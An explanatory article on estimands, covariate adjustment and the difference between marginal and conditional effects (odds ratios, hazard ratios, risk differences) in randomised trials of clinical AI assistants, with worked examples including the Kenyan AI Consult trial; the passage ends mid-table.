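# Covariate adjustment and estimands in randomised trials of clinical AI assistants

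## What does a randomised trial of a clinical AI assistant measure?

A clinical AI assistant is software that gives a clinician advice, alerts, predictions or draft text during care, while the clinician decides what to do. A randomised trial of such an assistant randomly assigns patients to receive care with or without it and compares the two groups' outcomes. Hospitals, companies and regulators increasingly base claims about these tools on such trials. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a review of the field, describes them as the gold standard for evaluating safety and efficacy.

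Much of what a trial can show depends on two ideas from the statistics of drug trials. The estimand is an exact statement of the treatment effect the trial aims to estimate. Covariate adjustment means using what researchers knew about the patients beforehand when estimating that effect.

### From the screen to the patient

Penda Health is a social enterprise that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe the assistant Penda uses, AI Consult, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. As the officer types notes into the electronic record, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model (software that produces text in response to text), processes them and returns guidance marked green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red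 for critical concerns. The officer can accept the guidance, change it or ignore it.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) includes a case described by Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The case shows that the tool can help, but not how often it does, or how often its alerts lead clinicians to refer healthy children to specialists.

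A model's accuracy on test cases does not show how much it will help clinicians. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, and let half of them use GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, alongside their usual references. The model alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who could use it and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 is long out of date and these scores are no guide to current models, but a tool can still score much higher than the people using it, because a clinician has to read the advice, believe it and act on it. The format of the advice also matters. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, it had a large effect on physicians' accuracy, and the standard format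 gave no clear gain over no advice.

Better clinical decisions may not improve patient outcomes. In the Kenyan trial, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the outputs behind red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice in full in about a fifth of those encounters. Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate treatment plan. Yet the trial found no clear difference in treatment failure within 14 days, which covered patients who came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Similarly, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review of predictive tools, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, that good benchmark performance has rarely led to better patient outcomes in prospective tests.

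### Why chance should choose the groups

Comparing visits in which clinicians used an assistant with visits in which they did not can confuse the tool's effect with differences between the visits themselves. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians used the first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, in only about 60% of visits. They may have turned to it when a case puzzled them, or skipped it when the waiting room was full. Either habit would make the two sets of visits different even if the tool had no effect.

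Randomisation prevents a patient's condition from influencing which care the patient gets. It works only if nobody can predict the next assignment; otherwise a doctor who believes in the tool could steer suitable patients towards it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the main reporting standard for trials, lists another advantage: because the groups were formed by chance, researchers can use probability theory to express how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce.

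The discussion below uses an invented trial of an assistant that recommends doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much of it builds up. A hospital randomises 400 patients, and the clinician sees the recommendation for half of them. The outcome is kidney injury or death within seven days.

| | Kidney injury or death | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 20 | 180 | 200 |
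| Without the assistant | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The risk is 20/200, or 10%, with the assistant and 30/200, or 15%, without it. From these counts come three common measures of effect:

- The **risk difference** subtracts one risk from the other: 10% − 15% = −5 percentage points, or five fewer bad outcomes per 100 patients.
- The **risk ratio** divides them: 0.10/0.15 = 0.67. The risk with the assistant is two thirds of the risk without it.
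- The **odds ratio** divides odds instead of risks, where the odds are the patients with the outcome over the patients without it: (20/180)/(30/170) = 0.63.

A fourth measure, the **hazard ratio**, compares how fast events occur in the two groups at each moment, among patients who have not yet had one. Calculating it requires the time of every event, which this table does not include.

These numbers describe the same 400 people but can give quite different impressions. A risk ratio of 0.67 means five fewer bad outcomes per 100 patients here. If the risk without the assistant were 1.5%, the same ratio would mean five fewer per 1,000. For this reason, CONSORT recommends reporting both absolute and relative measures for yes-or-no outcomes. Readers also tend to mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio, which makes little difference when the outcome is rare but exaggerates the effect when it is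 common.

Another 400 patients would have given somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. For the risk difference, the usual formula takes the standard error

√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.033

and goes 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives an interval from −11.5 to +1.5 percentage points. So the trial is compatible with a large benefit and also with a small harm. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the interval would run from −7.0 to −3.0 and would exclude harm. An interval that includes zero does not show that a tool has no effect. Goh and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, which leaves room for a gain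 that many hospitals would want.

### What researchers knew beforehand

Randomised groups can differ by chance. Suppose that 100 of the 400 patients have reduced kidney function, and that under usual care 30% of them have the bad outcome, against 10% of everyone else. An even split would put 50 in each group, but about one time in twelve the split will be at least as uneven as 58 to 42. If the group without the assistant gets the 58, its expected risk is 15.8%, against 14.2% in the other group, even if the assistant has no effect. This chance difference of 1.6 percentage points is about a third of the effect in the table.

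Chance imbalances in baseline characteristics do not bias a trial, since they are as likely to favour one group as the other, and the ordinary confidence interval already allows for them. Testing baseline differences for significance is pointless, and the CONSORT guidelines advise against it, because chance caused the differences unless someone subverted the randomisation. The importance of an imbalance depends on its size and on how strongly the characteristic predicts the outcome.

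Kidney function on arrival is a baseline covariate, a characteristic recorded before randomisation. It is also prognostic, which means that it predicts the outcome. Covariate adjustment uses such information to estimate the treatment effect. In its simplest form, it compares the trial arms among patients with reduced kidney function, does the same among the rest, and combines the two results. *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), states that adjusting for prognostic covariates will generally make the estimate less variable and the confidence interval narrower. The information has to come from before randomisation. The dose a patient received on the first day also predicts kidney injury, but the assistant may have changed that dose, so adjusting for it could remove part of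 the effect under study.

Adjustment can also change which effect the trial estimates. The marginal effect, which the FDA calls unconditional, is the effect of moving a whole population from one treatment to the other. The conditional effect is the effect among patients who share the same covariate values. Odds ratios and hazard ratios are non-collapsible, meaning that the marginal and conditional effects can differ even when the conditional effect is the same in every subgroup.

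### Stating the effect in advance

The question "Does the dosing assistant work?" is too vague for a trial to answer. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) lists five attributes that together specify the question. For the vancomycin trial, they might be as follows.

| Attribute | In the vancomycin trial |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults in hospital who are starting intravenous vancomycin |
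| Treatments compared | The clinician chooses doses with version 1.0 of the assistant showing a recommendation, or with the hospital's usual guideline alone |
| Outcome | Kidney injury or death within seven days of the first dose |
| Summary measure | Marginal risk difference |
| Handling of later events | The patient's outcome counts even if the clinician overrides the recommended dose or stops vancomycin early |

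The last row concerns intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and change what the outcome means. Changing this row changes the question the trial answers, for example from the effect of having the assistant on the screen to the effect it would have if clinicians always followed its advice. The row omits death because the outcome already includes it. If the outcome had been kidney injury alone, the hospital would have had to specify how to handle a patient who died on day three with healthy kidneys.

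Kahan and colleagues distinguish the estimand from the estimator, which is the statistical method, and from the estimate, which is the resulting number. In the invented trial, the estimator is the subtraction of one proportion from the other, and the estimate is −5 percentage points. People often confuse the three, and Kahan and colleagues give an example of the problem this causes. Investigators compared dupilumab, an asthma drug, with placebo and described their analysis as intention-to-treat, a label that leads readers to expect the effect of assigning the drug, whatever patients did afterwards. But the investigators treated lung measurements as missing once a patient had stopped dupilumab or needed rescue treatment, and their statistical model in effect filled in what those measurements would have been otherwise. They therefore estimated the effect if patients kept taking the drug and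 never needed rescue treatment. That effect may well be worth estimating, but hardly anyone could have told from the label that it was the one being estimated.

ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) is the international guideline on this subject for drug trials. ICH is the council in which drug regulators and manufacturers agree common standards. Under the guideline, researchers should first settle the clinical question, then define the estimand, and only then choose a method to estimate it. An analysis is estimand-aligned if its method estimates the effect that the researchers named in advance.

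### Where software departs from drugs

In a drug trial, the patient takes the drug and has the outcome. With an AI assistant, the clinician receives the tool and the patient has the outcome, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. The software affects the patient only through the clinician's behaviour. A trial may therefore find no effect because the advice was poor or because good advice arrived in an unhelpful form.

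Each clinician also uses the tool repeatedly. A doctor in the vancomycin trial who sees a recommended dose for one patient may remember it when treating another in the group without the assistant, which would reduce the difference between the groups. Agweyu and colleagues avoided this by running a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns groups of patients instead of single patients. They randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed each officer's patients, about 90 on average, as a group. Clinicians can still change as they gain experience in such a trial. They may come to trust the tool too much or tire of its alerts, so its effect may differ between the first week and the tenth.

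The software can also change. The Kenyan trial tested version 2.0 of AI Consult, which produced its guidance automatically as officers wrote their notes, so we can infer little about it from the first version's 60% adoption. Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomised trials suit clinical AI badly, because a model may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. They are right that models change quickly, but a trial that holds the version fixed still gives a sound answer about that version. The difficulty is applying that answer to the next one. Agweyu and colleagues accept this limit and present their results as a benchmark for one moment in time. At a minimum, the estimand should specify the version as part of the treatments compared.

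Those results depend on how the data are analysed. In the raw counts, treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is in the direction of fewer failures with AI Consult. The adjusted risk difference was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, whereas the raw counts give between one and two more. The adjusted figures come from a model that accounts for the clinic and the clinical officer, and the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The largest clinic, Zimmerman, contributed 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without. The paper's summary calls the assistance safe, but its discussion cautions that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and had not specified in advance how to test for safety. A hospital could cite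 this paper for several different claims. What must an analysis show before anyone accepts that an AI assistant benefits patients, or that it does them no harm?

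## Why can two correct analyses of one trial give different effects?

In a very large trial of an AI assistant in intensive care, with death as the outcome, one statistician might count the deaths in each group and report an odds ratio of 0.85. Another could fit a logistic regression that includes how ill each patient was on arrival and report 0.77. Both analyses can be correct even if the two groups were equally ill. The first estimates the marginal effect and the second estimates the conditional effect, which usually differ for odds ratios.

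Logistic regression is the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes. It models the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and in its simplest form assumes that the treatment shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. Software reports that shift as an odds ratio, which is conditional on the covariates in the model.

### Writing the two effects down

Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1) with the assistant and Y(0) without it. Each outcome is coded 1 for death and 0 for survival. We can observe only one of the two for any patient. But because patients are randomised, the death rate among those who received the assistant differs only by chance from the rate we would have seen if everyone had received it.

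The risk of death would be p₁ = P(Y(1) = 1) if the whole population had the assistant and p₀ = P(Y(0) = 1) if nobody did. Among patients with covariate value x, these risks would be p₁(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) and p₀(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x).

| | Marginal effect | Conditional effect at X = x |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | p₁(x) − p₀(x) |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)] | [p₁(x)/(1 − p₁(x))] / [p₀(x)/(1 − p₀(x))] |

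These definitions involve no statistical model, as Van Lancker, Bretz and Dukes (2023) point out in *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, so researchers can decide which effect they want before they choose a method. Adding another prognostic covariate to X also changes the conditional odds ratio, however large the trial. Two trials of the same tool in the same kind of patient could therefore report different odds ratios because one adjusted for age and the other for age and severity.

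Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, argue that "conditional" describes an effect and "adjusted" describes an analysis, so the two terms shouldn't be used interchangeably, as they often are. An analysis can use covariates and still estimate the marginal effect, for instance by standardisation, which predicts every patient's outcome under both treatments and averages the predictions.

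### The FDA's example

The FDA's guidance on covariate adjustment includes a hypothetical drug trial in which half of the target population has a biomarker and the outcome is treatment success. The risk differences below are calculated from the FDA's success rates.

| | Success on drug | Success on placebo | Odds ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarker-positive (half) | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 | 46.7 points |
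| Biomarker-negative (half) | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 | 21.0 points |
| Everyone | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 | 33.8 points |

Among biomarker-positive patients, the odds of success are 0.80/0.20 = 4 on the drug and 0.333/0.667 = 0.5 on placebo, so the odds ratio is 4/0.5 = 8. Among biomarker-negative patients, the odds are 0.25/0.75 = 0.333 on the drug and 0.04/0.96 = 0.0417 on placebo, so the odds ratio is again 8.

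Because the two halves of the population are equal in size, the overall success rate is the average of their rates, which is (80 + 25)/2 = 52.5% on the drug and (33.3 + 4)/2 = 18.7% on placebo. The odds are then 0.525/0.475 = 1.105 and 0.187/0.813 = 0.230, so the odds ratio for the whole population is 4.8, even though it is 8 in each half.

The risk differences cause no such trouble. The average of 46.7 and 21.0 is 33.8, which is also the difference between 52.5 and 18.7.

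The difference between the two effects is not due to confounding, which would require the biomarker to be more common in one arm than in the other. Here, half of each arm has it. A bigger trial would not remove the difference either, because these are the true rates in the population, with no sampling error.

### Why the odds ratio shrinks

If the odds ratio is 8, a patient whose chance of success on placebo is p has a chance of 8p/(1 + 7p) on the drug. A 33.3% chance on placebo becomes 80% on the drug, and a 4% chance becomes 25%. Plotting the chance on the drug against the chance on placebo gives a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens, because no chance can exceed 100%.

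The two halves of the population are two points on the arch. The whole population is the midpoint of the straight line between them, because its placebo and drug success rates are each the average of the two halves' rates. That line passes below the arch. At a placebo rate of 18.7%, the arch is at 64.7%, which is the drug success rate needed for a marginal odds ratio of 8. The midpoint is at 52.5%, so the marginal odds ratio is less than 8. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which states that for an arched curve, the average of the heights is lower than the height at the average.

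The same graph shows why the marginal odds ratio can be closer to 1 than a constant conditional odds ratio but can never cross 1. On the diagonal, the treatment makes no difference, so the two rates are equal and the odds ratio is 1. Both halves of the population are above the diagonal, so the line between them is too. Its midpoint is therefore between the diagonal and the arch, where the odds ratio is 8. For a treatment that lowers a risk, the curve is below the diagonal and the same argument applies in reverse. If the treatment has no effect in any subgroup, every point is on the diagonal and the marginal odds ratio is exactly 1. All of this assumes that the arms contain the same mix of patients and that the conditional odds ratio is constant.

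Kenah (2023), in *Rothman diagrams*, uses this kind of graph to state a general rule. A measure is collapsible if and only if, for every value of the measure, the points that share that value lie on a straight line. The lines are straight for the risk difference and the risk ratio, and curved for the odds ratio and the hazard ratio.

The bend in the curve keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Adding the risk difference of 46.7 percentage points from the biomarker-positive half to a 60% chance of success on placebo gives an impossible prediction of 107%, whereas applying an odds ratio always gives a probability between 0 and 1. Daniel and colleagues describe non-collapsibility as the inevitable result of bending the curve in this way.

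### Which measures are collapsible

Jansen, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, divide collapsible measures into two kinds. With a directly collapsible measure, such as the risk difference, the marginal effect is the average of the subgroup effects, weighted by subgroup size. With the other kind, such as the risk ratio, the weights also depend on baseline risk.

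In the FDA's example, the risk ratio is 2.4 for biomarker-positive patients and 6.25 for biomarker-negative patients. The simple average of the two is 4.3, but the marginal risk ratio is 52.5/18.7 = 2.8. Biomarker-positive patients account for 89% of the successes on placebo, so their risk ratio gets 89% of the weight (0.89 × 2.4 + 0.11 × 6.25 = 2.8).

| Measure | Collapsible? | How the marginal value relates to the subgroup values |
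|---|---|---|
| Risk difference, difference in means | Yes, directly | Average weighted by subgroup size |
| Risk ratio | Yes | Average weighted by subgroup size times control risk |
| Number needed to treat | No | Always within their range |
| Odds ratio | No | Can be outside their range |
| Hazard ratio | No | Can be outside their range, and changes during follow-up |

The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the risk difference, or how many patients must have the treatment for one more to benefit. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) show in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that it is non-collapsible, but that its overall value always lies within the range of the subgroup values.

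Two correct analyses can also give different effects when the outcome is continuous. A difference in mean scores is collapsible, but Cohen's d, which divides that difference by the standard deviation, is not. Wüthrich and Hothorn (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Marginal and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, explain that adjusting for a baseline score accounts for some of the variation between patients. This leaves a smaller standard deviation, so Cohen's d is larger even if the difference in means is unchanged.

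### Hazard ratios and the patients who remain

A hazard ratio compares only patients who have not yet had an event, and if the treatment is effective, those patients become less alike across the two groups over time. Suppose that half of the patients in an intensive care trial are severely ill and die at a rate of 0.10 per day, while the other half die at 0.01 per day. If an assistant halves both rates, the average rates on the first day are 0.0275 with the assistant and 0.055 without it, so the marginal hazard ratio is 0.5.

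By day 20, many of the severely ill patients in the group without the assistant have died, so they make up only 14% of that group's survivors, compared with 29% in the group with the assistant. The average death rate among survivors is now 0.0180 with the assistant and 0.0228 without it, and the marginal hazard ratio has risen to 0.79. The assistant is still halving every patient's death rate, but a reader could easily conclude from the higher ratio that the benefit was wearing off.

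Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda (2026), in *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates*, give a formula for one common model of how patients' underlying risks vary:

marginal HR at time t = HR × (1 + θA) / (1 + θA × HR)

Here HR is the constant conditional hazard ratio, θ is the variance of the underlying risks, and A is the hazard that has built up by time t without the treatment. At the start A is zero, so the marginal and conditional hazard ratios are equal. With an HR of 0.5 and θ = 1, the marginal hazard ratio is 0.67 once A reaches 1, and it continues to rise towards 1 as A grows.

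Most trials report one hazard ratio from a Cox model, the standard regression for times to events, which assumes that the ratio is constant over time. When the conditional hazard ratio is constant, the marginal one generally isn't, so the single marginal figure depends on how long the trial followed its patients. Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda call the difference between the two ratios a bias, because they take the conditional one as the truth. Daniel and colleagues treat the marginal hazard ratio as a legitimate effect, provided that its definition includes the length of the trial. On either view, comparing unadjusted hazard ratios from a 30-day trial and a one-year trial is risky.

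Comparing survival on a fixed day avoids the problem. In the example, 64% of patients with the assistant and 48% of those without it are alive on day 20. The difference of 16 percentage points is the average of the differences in the two subgroups, 23 points among the severely ill and 9 among the rest.

### When the gap matters

The gap is usually too small to notice when the outcome is rare. For example, two equal groups of patients might have risks of 0.5% and 3.5% under usual care, and an assistant might have a conditional odds ratio of 0.77 in both.

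1. In the low-risk group, the odds without the assistant are 0.005/0.995 = 0.00503. Multiplying by 0.77 gives 0.00387, which is a risk of 0.385%.
2. In the high-risk group, the odds are 0.035/0.965 = 0.0363. Multiplying by 0.77 gives 0.0279, which is a risk of 2.717%.
3. The average risk is 1.551% with the assistant and 2% without it.
4. The odds for everyone are therefore 0.01576 and 0.02041, and the marginal odds ratio is 0.772.

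The odds ratio barely changes even though one group has seven times the risk of the other. When risks are this low, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, which is collapsible.

The next table keeps the conditional odds ratio at 0.77 and changes only the risks under usual care.

| Risks in two equal groups | Average risk | Marginal odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 3.5% | 2% | 0.772 |
| 35% and 45% | 40% | 0.772 |
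| 10% and 70% | 40% | 0.846 |

The last row is the intensive care trial from the start of this section, where severity of illness separates patients who will probably live from those who will probably die. The middle row has the same average risk but a much weaker covariate, and the gap almost disappears. A large gap therefore requires both a common outcome and a covariate that strongly predicts it.

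The gap between the conditional and marginal odds ratios also depends on how strongly the covariate affects the outcome. In an artificial example from Daniel and colleagues, the covariate moves patients from almost no chance of the outcome to near certainty, and a conditional odds ratio of 10 becomes a marginal one of 1.6. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) gives a milder example in an appendix, where the untreated risks are 18% and 62% and a conditional odds ratio of 2.7 becomes a marginal one of 2.2. Moving the two risks further apart brings the marginal odds ratio closer to 1.

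Even when an outcome is rare overall, the odds ratio for a whole trial can differ from the odds ratio within each group if the outcome is common in a small group. Colnet and colleagues give an invented example of a trial with 100 women and 1,000 men in each arm. Only 26 of the 1,100 untreated patients, or 2.4%, have the outcome. The treatment raises the risk from 20% to 60% in women and from 0.6% to 3.5% in men. This multiplies the odds by 6.0 in each sex, but by only 3.9 in the whole trial. Researchers should therefore check the groups in which most of the events occur before relying on an outcome being rare.

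### Three reasons why adjustment changes a result

An adjusted odds ratio can differ from an unadjusted one because of non-collapsibility, chance imbalance between the arms, or a treatment effect that varies between patients. Kenah argues that imbalance and real variation in the effect produce large differences much more easily than non-collapsibility does.

Chance imbalance between trial arms can make adjusted and unadjusted effects differ. In the vancomycin trial, the 58 to 42 split of patients with reduced kidney function would produce an unadjusted odds ratio of about 0.88 even if the assistant had no effect. Comparing patients with similar kidney function would give 1.0. Non-collapsibility could not have caused this difference, because it never produces an apparent effect where there is none. Imbalance also tends to shrink as a trial grows, while the gap due to non-collapsibility remains.

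Imbalance can reverse the direction of an effect. Kenah illustrates this with a non-randomised study of 1,314 women in Newcastle. Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to die within 20 years, with an odds ratio of 0.69, because the older women smoked less. Adjusting for age changed the odds ratio to 1.54. Given the risks of death in that study, non-collapsibility could have lowered the odds ratio from 1.54 only as far as 1.23. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the odds ratio was 1.08 from the raw counts and 0.77 after adjustment, so there too something other than non-collapsibility must explain most of the change.

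The causes are often harder to separate. Daniel and colleagues reanalysed a trial of ursodeoxycholic acid in 188 patients with a chronic liver disease. The unadjusted hazard ratio was 0.47, and the hazard ratio conditional on bilirubin, a blood marker of liver function, was 0.42. Two methods that used bilirubin but still estimated the marginal hazard ratio gave 0.45 and 0.48, on either side of the unadjusted figure. This suggests that imbalance in bilirubin mattered little and that non-collapsibility explains most of the gap between 0.47 and 0.42. With so few patients, though, it is hard to be sure.

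**Effects that truly vary.** Suppose that a diagnostic assistant helps only in hard cases, which are a fifth of the total.

| | Missed without assistant | Missed with assistant | Odds ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases (80%) | 5% | 5% | 1.00 | 0 points |
| Hard cases (20%) | 40% | 20% | 0.375 | −20 points |
| All cases | 12% | 8% | 0.64 | −4 points |

The conditional odds ratio here differs between easy and hard cases. A logistic regression that includes difficulty but assumes a constant effect would give a single odds ratio of about 0.60, which is wrong for both groups. The FDA warns that such results can be difficult to interpret when the model is wrong and effects differ substantially between subgroups. The marginal risk difference of −4 points is still correct for this mix of cases, but it doesn't show that four in five patients gain nothing.

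Whether an effect varies between patients can depend on the measure. In the FDA's example, the odds ratio is 8.0 in both halves of the population, but the risk difference is 46.7 percentage points in one half and 21.0 in the other. Jansen and colleagues note that a prognostic factor will always modify the effect on at least one scale. Anyone claiming that a tool works equally well for everyone therefore needs to specify the measure.

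### The effect for one kind of patient and the average of such effects

"Conditional effect" can mean several things. Remiro-Azócar, Phillippo and colleagues (2025), in *Marginal and conditional summary measures*, distinguish the conditional effect at given covariate values from the average of those effects across a population. In the diagnostic example, the conditional odds ratios are 1.00 for easy cases and 0.375 for hard ones. Averaging their logarithms with weights of 80% and 20%, then converting back, gives an odds ratio of 0.82.

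This average covers the same patients as the marginal odds ratio of 0.64, so "population-average" could describe either one. The marginal effect is found by averaging the risks across groups and then comparing them, while the average conditional effect is found by comparing the risks within each group and then averaging the results. The marginal value is further from 1 than the average conditional value, so the rule about shrinking towards 1 no longer holds once effects vary between groups.

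Some software reports a third version, the conditional effect at the average covariate values. For difficulty, that average is one-fifth of the way from an easy case to a hard one, a value no patient has. The calculation makes more sense for a continuous covariate such as age, but it can still mislead. If a tool helps mainly the youngest and the oldest patients, its effect at the average age will understate its average effect.

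For risk differences, the marginal effect and the average conditional effect in the trial's own patients have the same estimate. Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* that only the uncertainty differs. The uncertainty for the marginal effect includes the chance that another sample would have contained a different mix of patients, while the uncertainty for the average conditional effect takes the mix as given.

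For odds ratios, the choice between a marginal and a conditional effect can change which tool looks better. Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2025) show this for medical treatments in *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions*. They had previously disagreed about which effect to prefer, and concluded that the two are answers to different questions.

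The same conflict can arise in the diagnostic example when we compare tool A, the assistant that helps only in hard cases, with tool B, which has an odds ratio of 0.70 in every case.

| | Average conditional odds ratio | Marginal odds ratio | Diagnoses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.82 | 0.64 | 8.0% |
| Tool B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 9.2% |

Tool B has the better average conditional odds ratio and is the better choice for the 80% of patients whose cases are easy. Tool A has the better marginal odds ratio, and a hospital using it would miss 12 fewer diagnoses per 1,000 cases than one using tool B.

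## Which effect should a decision about an AI tool rest on?

The marginal effect favours tool A and the average conditional effect favours tool B. Statisticians have long disagreed about which kind of effect a trial should report as its main result. Some want the result to describe a whole population, and others want it to describe patients like the one in front of the doctor.

### The case for marginal effects

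Estimating a marginal effect requires few assumptions. If researchers randomise the patients and follow up all of them, they can compare the death rates in the two groups without a statistical model. A conditional effect usually comes from a regression, and Van Lancker and colleagues point out that if a logistic regression model is wrong, it may be unclear what its odds ratio estimates. Conditional odds ratios are also more prone to bias in small samples than marginal ones, according to *Decreased Susceptibility of Marginal Odds Ratios to Finite-sample Bias* (2021).

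Marginal effects also describe what would happen if everyone had the tool, which is the question policymakers ask. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, observe that clinical and regulatory decisions almost always rely on effects in populations, not in individuals. The statistician Tim Morris, in *marginal and conditional are relative*, prefers marginal effects by default, partly because they remind readers that the result is an average over people who differ.

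### The case for conditional effects

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, and Stephen Senn, a statistician who has worked in drug development, think that such averages mislead. In *Commentary on Improving Precision and Power in Randomized Trials for COVID-19 Treatments* (2021), they use the example of GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in 41,021 patients with heart attacks. Compared with an older drug, t-PA lowered the risk of death within 30 days by an average of 1.1 percentage points. But a minority of high-risk patients dominated that average, and the median reduction was only 0.7 points. Harrell and Senn report little evidence that the odds ratio varied with any of six patient characteristics. If it is much the same for everyone, a doctor can combine it with a patient's own risk to estimate how much the patient would benefit from t-PA.

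A marginal effect also depends on who enrolled. Trial patients volunteer and must meet the entry criteria, so they are not a random sample of the people whom doctors will treat. Harrell (2026), in *Statistical Models Answer the Fundamental Clinical Question and Provide Clinical Trial Estimands*, gives an example in which the marginal risk difference is 8.7 points among trial participants with an average age of 70, but the same model gives 13.0 points in a younger population with more women. Senn (2013), in *When relevance is irrelevant*, therefore recommends first analysing the trial on a scale where effects add up, such as the logarithm of the hazard, and then doing the further modelling needed to work out what the result means in practice.

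Harrell also answers the objection that the model may be wrong. In an invented trial, two characteristics affect the outcome but the researchers have measured only one. The true risk difference is 23.1 percentage points for one type of patient and 19.0 for the other. A logistic regression that omits the unmeasured characteristic gives 23.2 and 18.9. The marginal risk difference of 21.1 points is correct for the population but differs from the true value for each type of patient by about two points.

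This is a good defence against a small error, but the example assumes that the treatment has the same odds ratio for everyone. That is less plausible for an AI assistant than for a drug that dissolves clots, because an assistant's benefit depends on what the clinician would have done without it. Tool A helps only in hard cases, but a regression with a constant odds ratio would estimate that it also prevents about two missed diagnoses per 100 easy cases.

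Marginal and conditional effects are also less distinct than the argument implies. Morris imagines two identical trials, one in London and one in Aberdeen. Each reports a marginal odds ratio, but that ratio is conditional on the trial's city. No one can condition on everything that predicts an outcome, and Harrell accepts in *Randomized Clinical Trials Do Not Mimic Clinical Practice, Thank Goodness* that conditional estimates average over whatever the model leaves out. Researchers always have to choose which characteristics to average over, and the right choice depends on the decision.

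### Do conditional effects carry over better?

Harrell and Senn argue that conditional odds ratios apply more readily to patients outside the trial. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues worked out what each effect depends on, and their results only partly support this claim.

If the conditional odds ratio is the same for every patient, it stays the same in any population, but the marginal odds ratio still changes with the distribution of every characteristic that predicts the outcome, including those that do not influence how well the treatment works. If the conditional odds ratio varies between patients, its average also changes between populations, but only with the mix of effect modifiers, the characteristics that alter the odds ratio. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues conclude that marginal effects need weaker assumptions than conditional effects within a trial, but probably stronger ones when applied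 to other populations.

In the intensive care trial from the previous section, half of the patients are less ill and half are severely ill, and the conditional odds ratio is 0.77 in both groups. At a second hospital, 20% of patients are less ill and 80% are severely ill.

| | Risk without assistant | Risk with assistant | Deaths avoided per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 10.0% | 7.9% | 21 |
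| Severely ill | 70.0% | 64.2% | 58 |
| Trial hospital | 40.0% | 36.1% | 39 |
| Second hospital | 58.0% | 53.0% | 50 |

The assistant has the same effect on each type of patient in both hospitals, but the marginal risk difference rises from 3.9 points in one to 5.0 in the other, and the marginal odds ratio moves from 0.85 to 0.82. The risk difference can vary across hospitals even though it is collapsible.

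Suppose the second hospital knows only its overall death rate, 58%, and tries to predict its benefit from a single number in the trial report.

| Number taken from the trial | Predicted deaths avoided per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Marginal risk difference (−3.9 points) | 39 |
| Marginal odds ratio (0.85) | 41 |
| Marginal risk ratio (0.90) | 57 |
| Conditional odds ratio (0.77) | 65 |

All four predictions differ from the true figure of 50, and the one based on the conditional odds ratio is the furthest off. That ratio, 0.77, applies to patients of a given type, so the hospital has to use it within each type and then average the resulting risks. Applying it to the overall death rate wrongly treats it as a marginal effect.

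A hospital with more information has better options:

| What the second hospital uses | What it needs to know | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's marginal effect | Nothing more | Its patients and their response to the assistant resemble the trial's |
| The risk difference for each type of patient | Its share of each type | Each type gains as many percentage points as in the trial |
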